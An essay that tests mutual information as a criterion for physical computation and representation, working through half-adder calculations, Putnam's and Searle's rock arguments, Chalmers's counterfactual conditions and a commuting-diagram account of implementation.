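# Mutual information as a test of physical computation and of representation in neural networks

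## What mutual information measures

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Engineers use it to work out how much data a noisy line can carry, and statisticians use it as a general measure of correlation. Some writers define a physical process as a computation when it sets up mutual information of the right kind. They also define an inner state of a system, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network, as a representation of something when the two share mutual information. If either definition worked, we could use statistics to settle which physical processes compute or which inner states represent, questions philosophers have argued over for decades.

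In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon set meaning aside. He granted that messages often refer to things in the world, but called this irrelevant to the engineering problem. A telegraph system has to work for every message a sender might choose, so the engineer cares only that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages. Anyone who derives representation from mutual information is therefore trying to recover what Shannon left out. The attempt could succeed, since meaning might consist in correlations of this kind, but the connection needs an argument.

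### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, give the example of a variable with four values, a, b, c and d, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best strategy asks "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?", and stops as soon as the value is certain. This takes 1.75 questions on average, and the formula for entropy gives the same figure:

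H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = 1.75 bits.

The smallest possible average number of yes/no questions needed to determine X lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1. For example, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bit, but learning the result of a single toss takes one question. Asking about long runs of tosses together can bring the average per toss as close to H(X) as desired.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, after someone has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference:

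I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent and equals H(X) when Y is an exact copy of X. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) works through an intermediate case, in which Y copies a fair bit but flips it with some fixed probability. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is only 0.53 bit, compared with 1 bit for a perfect copy. The variables need not be numbers. *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes that mutual information applies equally to words in a text or amino acids in a DNA sequence, and that it registers nonlinear correlations as well as linear ones.

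Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X when Z is already known. The readings of two thermometers in one room have high mutual information because both track the temperature. But if the thermometers err independently, someone who already knows the true temperature learns nothing more about one reading from the other, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

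Now suppose that a clerk reads one thermometer and copies the reading into a logbook, looking at nothing else. The logbook cannot carry more information about the temperature than the thermometer did. This is the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Cover and Thomas prove it by splitting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

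I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The second term on the left is zero, because the logbook adds no information for someone who has seen the thermometer. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. It holds for every kind of processing. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) applies it to networks in which each layer takes its input only from the layer before, so information about the original input cannot increase from one layer to the next.

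If the clerk rounds to the nearest degree, the logbook is coarse-grained, meaning that it groups many detailed physical states into a few that count as the same. A wire in a computer can have any voltage within a range, but engineers treat all the low voltages as "0" and all the high ones as "1". Shannon treated continuous signals similarly in the final part of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, dividing the continuum into a large but finite number of small regions and treating them as discrete symbols. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted the activation of each artificial neuron into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1 before calculating mutual information. By the data-processing inequality, merging states can only lower the mutual information or leave it unchanged. A claim that one physical object carries a certain number of bits about another must therefore specify which physical differences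 count.

### The half adder

A half adder is a circuit that adds two binary digits. The online essay *Pondering computation in the real world* describes one that a hobbyist can build at home, with two toggle switches for input and a green and a red light for output. We can read the green light as 1 and the red light as 2. With both switches down, both lights stay dark (0 + 0 = 0). Raising either switch alone turns on the green light (0 + 1 = 1 or 1 + 0 = 1), and raising both turns on only the red light (1 + 1 = 2).

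Toss a fair coin to set each switch. The four settings are equally likely, so the input has an entropy of 2 bits. The outputs 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives

H(output) = ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

The switches fully determine the lights, so knowing the input leaves no uncertainty about the output, and I(input;output) = 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 bits. Starting from the output gives the same result. An output of 0 or 2 reveals both switches. An output of 1 leaves two equally likely settings, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and it occurs half the time, so H(input|output) is 0.5 bit and I(input;output) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. The missing half bit is the information about which switch was up when the output is 1. The lights don't show this, and if the inputs are discarded, losing it must release at least a certain amount of heat.

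The same subtraction works for any deterministic arithmetic. *The average amount of information lost in multiplication* applies it to the product of two whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to N. The inputs hold 2 log₂ N bits, and the loss grows only in proportion to log log N. For large N, the product therefore retains nearly all the information about the two factors, even though finding them may be very hard.

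The half adder's red light is the output of an AND gate, on only if both switches are up, and its green light is the output of an exclusive-or gate, on only if exactly one is up. *On the Information Engine of Circuit Design* lists output entropies of 0.81 bit for the AND gate and 1.0 bit for the exclusive-or gate. These add up to 1.81 bits, more than the 1.5 bits of the pair, because the lights are not independent, since the green one is always off when the red one is on. The difference of 0.31 bit is the mutual information between the two lights.

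Conditioning can create a dependence as well as remove one. In the circuit, two separate coins set the switches, so the switches are independent. They become dependent once the output shown by the lights is known. If the output is 1 and the first switch is up, for example, the second must be down. Cover and Thomas use the same example, the sum of two fair bits, for which I(first;second) is 0 and I(first;second|output) is half a bit.

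### Symmetry

The two calculations for the half adder agreed because I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X). Scarlett explains this by saying that X and Y reveal an equal amount about each other, but concedes that this may not be so intuitive. Seeing the lights leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the switches, while seeing the switches leaves none about the lights, yet the reduction in uncertainty is 1.5 bits both ways.

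Mutual information is symmetric, which makes it an awkward basis for a theory of representation. A thermometer reading carries as many bits about the temperature of a room as the temperature carries about the reading, but people take the thermometer to represent the room and never the reverse. Computation also has a direction, from input to output. The direction has to come from something other than mutual information, such as the order of events in time, causation, or how someone uses the device. The formula also applies when both variables are the same, and since I(X;X) = H(X), every variable carries complete information about itself.

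### Ensembles and single cases

Every figure for the half adder assumed that coin tosses set the switches. If both switches are always up, the red light stays on and the sum is correct, but the mutual information is zero because the output never varies. If each switch is up only one time in ten, the outputs 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the same circuit has a mutual information of 0.76 bit. The set of possible cases, with their probabilities, is called the ensemble. Mutual information is a property of the ensemble, so a photograph of the circuit with both switches up and the red light on does not determine its value.

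In *Back to Bits*, Hawkins and Vuduc (2025) want to rate computer hardware by the mutual information between its inputs and outputs. To avoid choosing input probabilities, they take the largest value over all input distributions. For the half adder that maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Someone still has to decide which inputs count as possible, which is easy for a circuit with two switches but much harder for a rock.

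Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that Shannon's measure has little to do with individual objects. A source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is as long and complex as a novel. They quote the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who found the probabilistic definition convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a novel, or to a translation of a novel relative to the original. His alternative measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and it also defines mutual information between two individual strings. Under suitable conditions, Shannon's quantity is the average of Kolmogorov's, but the two remain different quantities. Shannon's mutual information alone therefore cannot support a claim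 that a particular brain state at a particular moment represents a particular cat. The claim also requires an ensemble that includes that moment and a reason for choosing that ensemble.

### Relabelling

The rule that assigns numbers to the lights is an interpretation map, and nothing in the wiring dictates it. The author of *Pondering computation in the real world* imagines swapping the labels on the two lights:

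| Switches | Lights | Probability | Green = 1, red = 2 | Green = 2, red = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | Both dark | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One up | Green | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both up | Red | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

On the second reading, 0 + 1 makes 2 and 1 + 1 makes 1, which is not addition. The circuit has not changed, so the essay concludes that the computation cannot be a function of the physical dynamics alone and may also depend on an observer.

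This relabelling does not change the bit count, however. The three outputs still have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in some order, and entropy depends only on these probabilities, so H(output) and I(input;output) are still 1.5 bits. Any one-to-one relabelling of the inputs or outputs also leaves both quantities unchanged. A commenter on the essay took this as a reason to think that the circuit is in some way inherently computational, because even a person who refuses to call it an adder must admit that the mutual information between input and output is high. Hawkins and Vuduc also count the invariance as a merit, since a measure of performance should not depend on how anyone encodes or names strings of bits.

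But the invariance also means that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge. Randomly shuffling the inputs of a deterministic function leaves its mutual information unchanged. For the half adder, there are 81 ways to assign one of three outputs to each of the four switch settings. Of these, 36 use all three outputs, and all 36, including addition, have exactly 1.5 bits of mutual information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby propose adding a little noise, so that inputs near the boundary between two answers give less certain outputs than inputs far from it. This helps only if some inputs are already nearer to one another than others, and mutual information does not determine which inputs are near each other.

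The invariance under renaming does not extend to relabellings that merge states. Someone who notes only whether any light is on treats outputs 1 and 2 as the same and gets 0.81 bit from the circuit, while someone who watches only the green light gets 1 bit. The figure of 1.5 bits depends on treating the three patterns of light as three different outputs and on tossing a fair coin for each switch.

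## Computation defined as the creation of mutual information

Most people would say that calculators compute and rocks do not, but the difference is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) opens with this puzzle. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, report that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a given system is computing, and that some claim every physical event is a computation. In the half adder example, swapping the labels on the lights meant the device no longer performed addition, but the lights still shared 1.5 bits of mutual information with the switches. Because mutual information doesn't depend on the labels, it is a natural candidate for a definition of computation.

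### Two versions of the definition

One version comes from an argument in the comments under *How to think like a quantum monadologist*, a post about consciousness and physics on the forum LessWrong. The participants were debating whether a chess computer, which is only atoms moving around, has chess in it, and whether a brick wall then has tennis in it, since it returns the ball. A commenter proposed a test. If observing the results of a physical process tells you something about the result of 2 + 3, the process implements the addition of 2 and 3. If it consistently tells you something about addition problems in general, it implements addition. The commenter treated chess similarly: a newcomer could learn something about the rules by playing against the chess computer Deep Blue, but nobody could learn the rules of tennis from a wall. (The commenter later added the condition "given yourself",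 to deal with far-fetched interpretations.)

Implementation comes in degrees on this view. Let R be the observed state of the device and C the correct answer to the problem. The device implements the computation to the extent that I(R;C) is above zero. When coin tosses set the half adder's switches, C is the sum, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the mutual information between the two lights and the sum is also 1.5 bits. The green light alone, which shows the exclusive-or of the switches, has 1 bit of mutual information with the sum, so an exclusive-or gate would count as implementing two-thirds of the addition.

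The other version measures the mutual information between the output and the input, without using the correct answer. Hawkins and Vuduc intend their rating to replace the flop, or floating-point operation, the usual unit of computing speed, because the flop counts a 64-bit multiplication and an 8-bit one equally. They multiply the mutual information per operation by the number of operations per second. Two random 8-bit integers supply 16 bits of input. A circuit that only compares them scores at most 1 bit, since it has two possible outputs. A circuit that adds two signed integers and stores the sum in 8 bits scores a little under 8 bits, because sums that don't fit are stored as the largest or smallest value in the range. Processing a number already known to be zero adds nothing to the score.

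Hawkins and Vuduc propose a measure of performance, and using it to decide which objects compute goes beyond their proposal. Horsepower, similarly, is a good way to rate engines but not to distinguish an engine from a waterfall.

The LessWrong version is better at identifying which function a device computes. In all 36 possible circuits that use all three outputs, the lights share 1.5 bits with the switches. The lights share 1.5 bits with the sum in only six of them, the half adder and its relabellings. The other 30 give the same output for two settings with different sums, so their lights share exactly 1 bit with the sum. But someone has to specify in advance that the lights should be compared with the sum.

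### What the process creates

Suppose someone tosses the coins and sets the switches while the battery is disconnected. Both lights are dark whatever the setting, so they share no information with the switches. Once the battery is connected, they share 1.5 bits. A display still showing the answer to an earlier, unrelated problem would also share no information with the new inputs at first, because that answer is independent of them.

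*[Incomplete] What is Computation Anyway?*, a LessWrong post that works through a paper on why people compute, considers the objection that this creates information out of nothing. The post's answer is that a total system conserves information but that information can flow between its parts. In the half adder, for example, connecting the battery makes the state of the lights depend on the switches but leaves their joint entropy unchanged. The joint entropy of two variables is the sum of their entropies minus their mutual information. For the switches and lights, this is 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 bits before the battery is connected and 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2 bits afterwards.

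The circuit also gains no information about anything outside it. Suppose each switch goes up when a sensor detects that its door is open, and each door is open half the time, independently of the other. If the sensors are wrong one time in ten, the switches carry only 1.06 bits about the doors, and by the data-processing inequality, the output of a computer that relies on the switches alone can't carry more. The lights may still be more convenient than the switches, for example for a guard who only wants to know how many doors are open.

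Philosophers disagree about whether a computation has to be about anything. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because they have semantic properties, which hurricanes and stomachs lack. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation and information*, deny that computation requires semantic properties. They point out that a computer can alphabetize a list of meaningless words and do arithmetic whether or not its digits correlate with anything in the environment. Input-output mutual information is compatible with their view, since the coin tosses that set the half adder's switches do not stand for anything.

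A more serious problem is that physical processes create mutual information all the time. In a related discussion on LessWrong, a commenter also defined measurement as the creation of mutual information. A thermometer carried into a room becomes correlated with the temperature, and mud becomes correlated with the shoe that steps in it. If creating mutual information is enough for computation, the mud computes. A defender of the definition could accept this and say that the mud computes something very simple, or could add a requirement that rules it out.

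### Wires, constants and primes

The table compares several devices connected to the same two switches, with a fair coin setting each switch.

| Device | Bits shared with the switches | Bits shared with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain wires | 2 | 1.5 |
| Half adder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive-or gate | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Lights that never change | 0 | 0 |

The wires, which run from each switch to its own lamp, score higher than the half adder. Hawkins and Vuduc accept this, since they regard communication as a computation that leaves the data unchanged. No device can score higher than the wires, because the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the input. The measure is reasonable for rating hardware, but as a definition of computation it gives the top score to a device that leaves its data unchanged.

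The LessWrong version also fails to distinguish the wires from the half adder. The switches determine the sum, so lamps that copy the switches share all 1.5 bits with it, and by this measure the wires implement addition as well as the half adder does. We could also require that the output carry no information about the input beyond the answer, that is, I(output;input|sum) = 0. The half adder passes this test, and the wires fail by half a bit because they also show which switch is up when the sum is 1. But a calculator that displays "2 + 3 = 5" fails too, because it shows the problem with the answer. Most real machines would also fail under close enough inspection, because their temperature and wear depend on the inputs, so the test works only after someone has decided which physical differences to ignore.

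Discarding information is often the purpose of a computation. *What is Computation Anyway?* describes computation as reducing a large input to something more succinct, but this reduction lowers the score when computation is measured by mutual information. For example, a wire carrying a random thousand-digit number scores about 3,322 bits. A program that tests whether the number is prime scores about 0.005 bit, because only about one such number in 2,300 is prime and the answer is almost always no. Choosing the inputs so that half are prime raises the score to 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no program can get.

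Like the lights that never change, a program whose output is always the same scores zero, however much work it does. For example, a program could take an even number greater than 2, search for two primes that add up to it, and report only whether it succeeded. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the output is always "yes" and the program scores zero. Hawkins and Vuduc note that engineers usually optimise constant operations away, which makes the zero seem right, but it may take a great deal of work to discover that a function is constant.

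The exclusive-or gate is a warning against testing inputs one at a time. Someone who knows only the first switch still has even odds on the light, and the same holds for the second switch, so each shares 0 bits with the output. Together they determine it:

I(first,second;output) = I(first;output) + I(second;output|first) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

Ciphers use the same property. If a sender combines a message with a random secret key in this way, the result shares no information with the message for anyone who lacks the key. The output of a computation can therefore depend on an input and still share no information with it, so a test for computation has to consider all the inputs together.

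For larger numbers, the scores still have little to do with how complicated the operation is. Hawkins and Vuduc plot the results of exclusive-or and addition for pairs of random 8-bit integers, with enough output bits to store every sum. Exclusive-or has 256 equally likely results, which gives 8 bits. Addition has 511 possible results, but those near the middle of the range are more likely than those near the ends, so the entropy is about 8.7 bits. An operation that passed both integers along unchanged would score 16 bits.

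Mutual information does not measure how hard a computation is. Multiplying two primes creates as much of it as factoring their product. There are 28 ways to choose two different primes below 20, ignoring order, so a random choice has an entropy of log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. Each product comes from only one pair, so a device that multiplies the primes and a device that factors the product each create about 4.8 bits of mutual information. The two amounts are also equal for primes of 500 digits each, although a laptop can multiply them almost instantly and no publicly known method could factor the product in a reasonable time.

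*What is Computation Anyway?* asks whether multiplication and factoring are the same from an information-theoretic perspective, and leaves the question open. They are the same in terms of mutual information if the factors are prime and their order does not matter. They differ if the process must *create* the information, because multiplication starts with the factors and correlates the product's register with them, while factoring starts with the product. The post instead suggests distinguishing them by what the person doing the calculation knew at the start, and asks whether computation is therefore subjective.

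### A sum that is always 5

The LessWrong commenter's first example, 2 + 3, is the hardest for the definition to handle. A single sum has only one possible case, so the answer is certain to be 5 and its entropy is zero. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so the answer's mutual information with anything else is also zero. The definition therefore gives a working calculator the same score as a rock. The same is true for the millionth digit of pi. Another commenter objected that mutual information relates random variables defined over a common set of possible cases, and asked what that set was supposed to be.

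Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, runs into the same difficulty in his essay *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. He sets logical truths aside, saying that he is still thinking through the formalism. He writes that in thermodynamics, knowing such truths does not count as negentropy, roughly the order that a machine can use up to do work, because a reversible computer, which never discards information, could derive them using arbitrarily little energy. His argument applies to reasoners who are logically omniscient, meaning that they already know every consequence of what they know, and he expects any lesser mind to be less efficient. This seems a fair simplification in an essay about thermodynamics. A theory of computation cannot adopt it, because a logically omniscient reasoner would already know the result of any calculation.

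One reply is to vary the inputs. If someone enters two random digits from 0 to 9, the sum has an entropy of 4.03 bits, and a working calculator's display has 4.03 bits of mutual information with it. This is the second half of the commenter's test, and Hawkins and Vuduc treat arithmetic the same way. Whether a calculator is computing 2 + 3 then depends partly on what it would have displayed for other inputs. That seems right to me at least for a calculator whose display is stuck at 5. It gives the correct answer to 2 + 3, but few people would say it is adding.

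But the reply excludes programs with no input. A program that prints the first million digits of pi does the same thing every time, so it scores zero. Piccinini and Scarantino note more generally that Shannon information requires uncertainty, while computation is compatible with deterministic variables and rules. A deterministic rule produces a zero when its inputs are also fixed. The half adder follows a deterministic rule, but its inputs vary, so it scores 1.5 bits. Piccinini and Scarantino define computation as manipulating a vehicle, such as a string of digits, according to a rule, so printing pi can qualify.

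Varying the inputs also changes what the information is about. Someone who sees a 5 on the display but did not see the keys learns that the digits were 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3, in some order. This is information about which keys were pressed. The person who pressed them already has it and wants to know the sum. For that person, the relevant quantity is

I(answer;display|problem) = 0,

because the problem determines the answer. The calculator provides 4.03 bits to a stranger and none to its user.

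The other reply is to drop the assumption that the user knows every logical consequence. *What is Computation Anyway?* points out that someone can know what a prime number is without knowing whether a particular number is prime. In this account, computation makes implicit knowledge explicit. If a child thinks 7 × 8 is equally likely to be 54 or 56, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit for her, and a calculator she trusts removes that uncertainty.

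This fits why people use calculators, but the amount of information now depends on the user. The same display gives the child 1 bit and her teacher none. The LessWrong commenter accepted that whether a process contains a computation depends on the observer, so statistics can't provide an observer-independent answer.

It also requires a different theory of probability. Standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth, so it cannot represent the child's uncertainty. She learns nothing from the keys she presses about whether the answer is 54 or 56. The display depends only on those keys, yet she learns 1 bit about the answer from it. The data-processing inequality would rule this out if she knew which display must follow from the keys, but she does not. The formula for mutual information can still be evaluated, but the theorems about it no longer apply in the usual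 way.

Another problem is that she trusts the calculator, so she goes from unsure to certain even if it is broken and displays 54 or 56 at random. We can't tell from her beliefs alone whether it works.

We can fix this by combining the two replies. We give the child many random multiplication problems, write down her guess before she looks at the display, and calculate I(answer;display|guess). A display that shows random numbers scores zero, while a working calculator scores above zero if her guesses leave some uncertainty about the correct answers. This is an ordinary mutual information, based on observed frequencies, and it does not depend on whether she trusts the device. But it does depend on how well she can multiply, and it falls to zero if she learns her times tables, even though the calculator works as before.

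## Whether a rock computes everything

A calculator scores above zero because its display changes with the problem. Some philosophers have argued that a rock can match any calculation just as well, if people are free to choose what its states stand for. The best-known argument is Hilary Putnam's proof, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind means running the right program, because if his proof works, a rock runs that program too.

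### Labelling the states

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof for an automaton that has no input and switches back and forth between two states, A and B:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from natural clocks around it, such as changing radiation, keep altering it.
2. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these ranges do not overlap.
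3. Let a mean "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and let b mean "in s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

Another program needs only another grouping, and a longer program needs only a longer or more finely divided period.

John Searle similarly argued that a brick wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them has the same structure as the word processor WordStar. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009), the University of Pittsburgh's account of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, uses Microsoft Word as the example instead. Searle's argument requires a complicated object, unlike Putnam's, which applies to any object that never repeats a state.

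### "Given yourself"

At first, mutual information does not seem to help against these arguments. Suppose coin tosses set the half adder's switches. After each toss, someone looks at the switches, works out the sum, and declares that the rock's current state stands for that sum. The declared output is always right, so it shares 1.5 bits of mutual information with the sum, the same amount as the half adder's lights.

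The LessWrong commenter who proposed the mutual information test replied that, with such a contrived map, the answer comes from the person who builds the map and the rock contributes nothing. This is why the commenter added the condition "given yourself". Let C be the result of the computation, R the state of the rock, and S everything the observer knows before looking at the rock. The test then uses the conditional mutual information I(C;R|S), which is zero for someone who has already worked out the sum, because they have no uncertainty left to remove. The declared output also adds no information about C, because it depends only on R and S, and the data-processing inequality therefore limits its information about C given S to I(C;R|S).

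The critic who had asked about the set of possible cases was not persuaded, arguing that a random variable is a map from those cases to values. Someone therefore has to specify the maps for the rock and the sum, and a suitable choice can produce any result. If the test excludes maps that come from the interpreter, then that exclusion determines the answer and the mutual information adds nothing. The first commenter answered that mutual information is well defined once we condition on the observer. The critic replied that the observer also needs a set of possible cases.

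In the coin example, the cases are explicit and I(C;R|S) is definitely zero. But it is zero because S describes someone who has already done the sum. Other choices of S give other results, including some that the defender of the test would not want.

### Two cases that break the condition

A calculator also scores zero for a reader who already knows the sum. The commenter acknowledged that I(C;R|S) can be zero for reasons other than the observer supplying the answer, so a score of zero can't show that the rock fails to compute.

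We could instead condition only on the interpretation map, M, and ignore whatever else the reader knows. For a calculator, M is the rule that matches ten shapes on the display to ten digits. M carries no information about the sum, so if the inputs are two random digits, I(C;R|M) is 4.03 bits even if the reader can add them without the calculator.

Unfortunately, a map can also contain the answer in disguise. Let C be 1 if exactly one of the half adder's switches is up, and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 if the rock is warmer than its median noon temperature, and 0 if it is cooler. Both are fair bits, and they are independent. A writer who knows both bits combines them with exclusive-or, K = C XOR R, and gives the reader a table based on K:

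| C | R | K | What the table tells the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (cool) | 0 | Warm means 1, cool means 0 |
| 0 | 1 (warm) | 1 | Warm means 0, cool means 1 |
| 1 | 0 (cool) | 1 | Warm means 0, cool means 1 |
| 1 | 1 (warm) | 0 | Warm means 1, cool means 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. A reader who has only the table still has even odds on C, so H(C|K) is 1 bit. A reader who also touches the rock knows C for certain. Therefore

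I(C;R|K) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit,

which is the highest possible score. For the writer, the same rock scores zero.

The table works like an exclusive-or cipher, such as the one-time pad in an example by Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind. The rock's temperature is the key, and the reader learns what the table's writer already knew. The formula cannot show whether the rock or the table supplied the information, because I(C;K|R) is also 1 bit. The table is as informative to someone who has touched the rock as the rock is to someone who has the table.

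The table also has to grow with the number of questions. A thousand independent yes-or-no questions would need a thousand-bit table, while a calculator can answer any number of questions with the same ten shapes. The LessWrong commenter likewise described the contrived interpretations as probably ever-expanding.

### Fixing the map in advance

Suppose the writer has to finish the table before anyone tosses the coins. The writer may study the rock for as long as they like, but the coins land later and do not affect the rock. The rock and the table together are then independent of C, so

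0 = I(C;R,M) = I(C;M) + I(C;R|M).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so both are zero. Someone using this table will be right only half the time. The half adder still scores 1.5 bits for the sum, because nobody adjusted its map (green is 1, red is 2) to the result of a toss.

The input has to vary as well. If the problem is always 2 + 3, the writer can declare in advance that every state of the rock means 5, and the map will always give the right answer. The map must also stay fixed while the input varies, since otherwise the writer can produce a new K after every toss.

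Jack Copeland made a related objection to Putnam and Searle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, they construct their maps when they already know the computation. People run a weather-forecasting program because they don't know its successive states in advance, so a map that requires those states is useless to them.

The critic on LessWrong was therefore partly right. Distinguishing rocks from calculators depends largely on restricting the maps, and mutual information does not supply that restriction. But the restriction is a rule about timing that applies equally to rocks and calculators, so no list of approved maps is needed. With the rule in place, mutual information does distinguish them.

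### Maps that do the calculation

The rule about timing leaves a loophole. Suppose someone fixes the map "read the two digits on the rock and add them", then draws two random digits and chalks them on the rock. The rock now shares 4.03 bits of mutual information with the sum, as many as a calculator's display does. The map was chosen without knowledge of the answer, but the person reading the rock does all the adding.

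John Norton, who wrote the University of Pittsburgh account, had a similar thought during Sprevak's talk. He guessed that finding Microsoft Word in a rock would take a map as richly structured as a computer, and that this might distinguish good cases of computing from bad ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson develops the idea with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. He asks whether a chess program that could consult a waterfall would need any less computation than one that couldn't. If not, the waterfall isn't computing the chess moves. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's robust mapping account likewise requires the computational structure to come from the physical system rather than the map.

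Mutual information doesn't take into account how much computation is needed to map a system's states to the values they are said to represent. A rock with the product of two 500-digit primes chalked on it has complete information about the factors, even though no reader could feasibly extract them.

### What would have happened otherwise

Another objection, from Chalmers, is that Putnam's proof shows only that the rock went from a to b on one occasion. To implement an automaton, a system must be one that would go to b whenever it was in a, however it got there. A slightly different gust of wind or burst of sunlight could have sent the rock into another state. Putnam argued that the rock's state determined the next one, but he assumed that the outside influences during the next interval were also known. Chalmers considers this illegitimate because the earlier state is supposed to determine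 the later one by itself. The rock must also have the transitions that the actual run never used. If C leads to D in the automaton, the rock must have a state that corresponds to C and would lead to one that corresponds to D, even if the actual run consists only of As and Bs.

Chalmers then shows that a rock can easily meet these requirements. It needs a "clock", a part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it. It also needs a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a mark on its surface. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the automaton's actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that starts from a state not yet covered, and so on until every state has a counterpart. All the required conditionals are then true. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because each state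 can lead to only one other. Requiring a varied input would also exclude these automata, but it would exclude the program that prints pi as well.

Mutual information captures part of what Chalmers wants, provided the experimenter sets the inputs at random. Suppose someone films the half adder in use, then plays the film while an assistant sets a second pair of switches to match the filmed ones. The mutual information between the filmed lights and the second pair of switches is 1.5 bits, although those switches cannot affect the film. If the assistant sets the second pair by flipping coins instead, the mutual information falls to zero. When the inputs are set at random, a correlation is therefore evidence of what the device would do if the switches were set differently.

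Mutual information provides no evidence about how a system would respond to inputs that never occur. If the switches are never both up and the other three settings are equally likely, a half adder with a broken red light scores 0.92 bit, the same as a working one. Chalmers's condition excludes the broken circuit because it would give the wrong output if both switches were up.

Testing what a machine computes internally is harder still. Chalmers imagines two machines that output zero for every number. One does nothing else, while the other first exhaustively tests whether the number is prime. Their outputs never vary, so both outputs have zero mutual information with the input. Their internal states do not reliably distinguish them either. Suppose the simple machine is given a dial and a recorder that stores every input, and each possible record is labelled with the state that the prime tester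 would have reached after those inputs. The simple machine then meets all the conditions for implementing the prime tester. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind. Mutual information also fails to rule out the simple machine, because a complete record of the inputs has full information about every intermediate result that depends on them. A parallel theorem for neural networks relies on the same freedom in choosing the map.

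Chalmers's solution is to describe a computation by many components, such as the squares on a tape, and to require a separate physical region for each. Each region must change as its component does, depending on the other regions and the input. Measuring mutual information one region at a time tests part of this requirement. If two plain wires run from the switches to two lamps, each lamp alone shares 0 bits with the exclusive-or of the switches, while the half adder's green light shares 1 bit. But a device that stored both switch settings behind every lamp would pass this test without calculating the exclusive-or anywhere.

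### Agreement between physical and abstract steps

Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, expresses implementation as an equation:

Π ∘ F = G ∘ Π.

F takes each physical state to the next one, Π is the coarse-graining that assigns an abstract state to each physical state, and G is the abstract rule. The equation requires that applying F and then Π gives the same result as applying Π and then G. So if two physical states have the same abstract state, the physical states that follow them must also share an abstract state.

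In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rock in the morning sun warms from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3 degrees. If we label T and T+2 as 0 and the other two temperatures as 1, the rock goes through 0101, like a NOT gate that receives its own output as input. The equation holds at every step that morning. If a cloud stops the warming at T+1, the label stays at 1 and the equation fails. Putnam's labels satisfy the equation if the only states considered are those on the rock's actual path. Dehghani presents the equation as a way to block arbitrary labelling, but it blocks these labels only if it must hold over a wider range of states and conditions, as Chalmers's conditionals do.

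Dehghani's robustness requirement is a more direct obstacle. The physical regions that stand for different abstract states must be more than 2ε apart, where ε is the uncertainty in the physical state, and each transition must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Putnam's regions have no gap between them. The rock changes continuously, so the last states in s₁ are arbitrarily close to the first states in s₂, which have the opposite label. In a digital circuit, by contrast, engineers leave a range of voltages between "0" and "1" unused.

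The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly suggests that the physical states grouped under one label should resemble one another. Chalmers is sceptical of objections to unnatural groupings because he sees no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. A minimum gap is easier to state precisely, but someone still has to choose which physical quantities to use to measure it.

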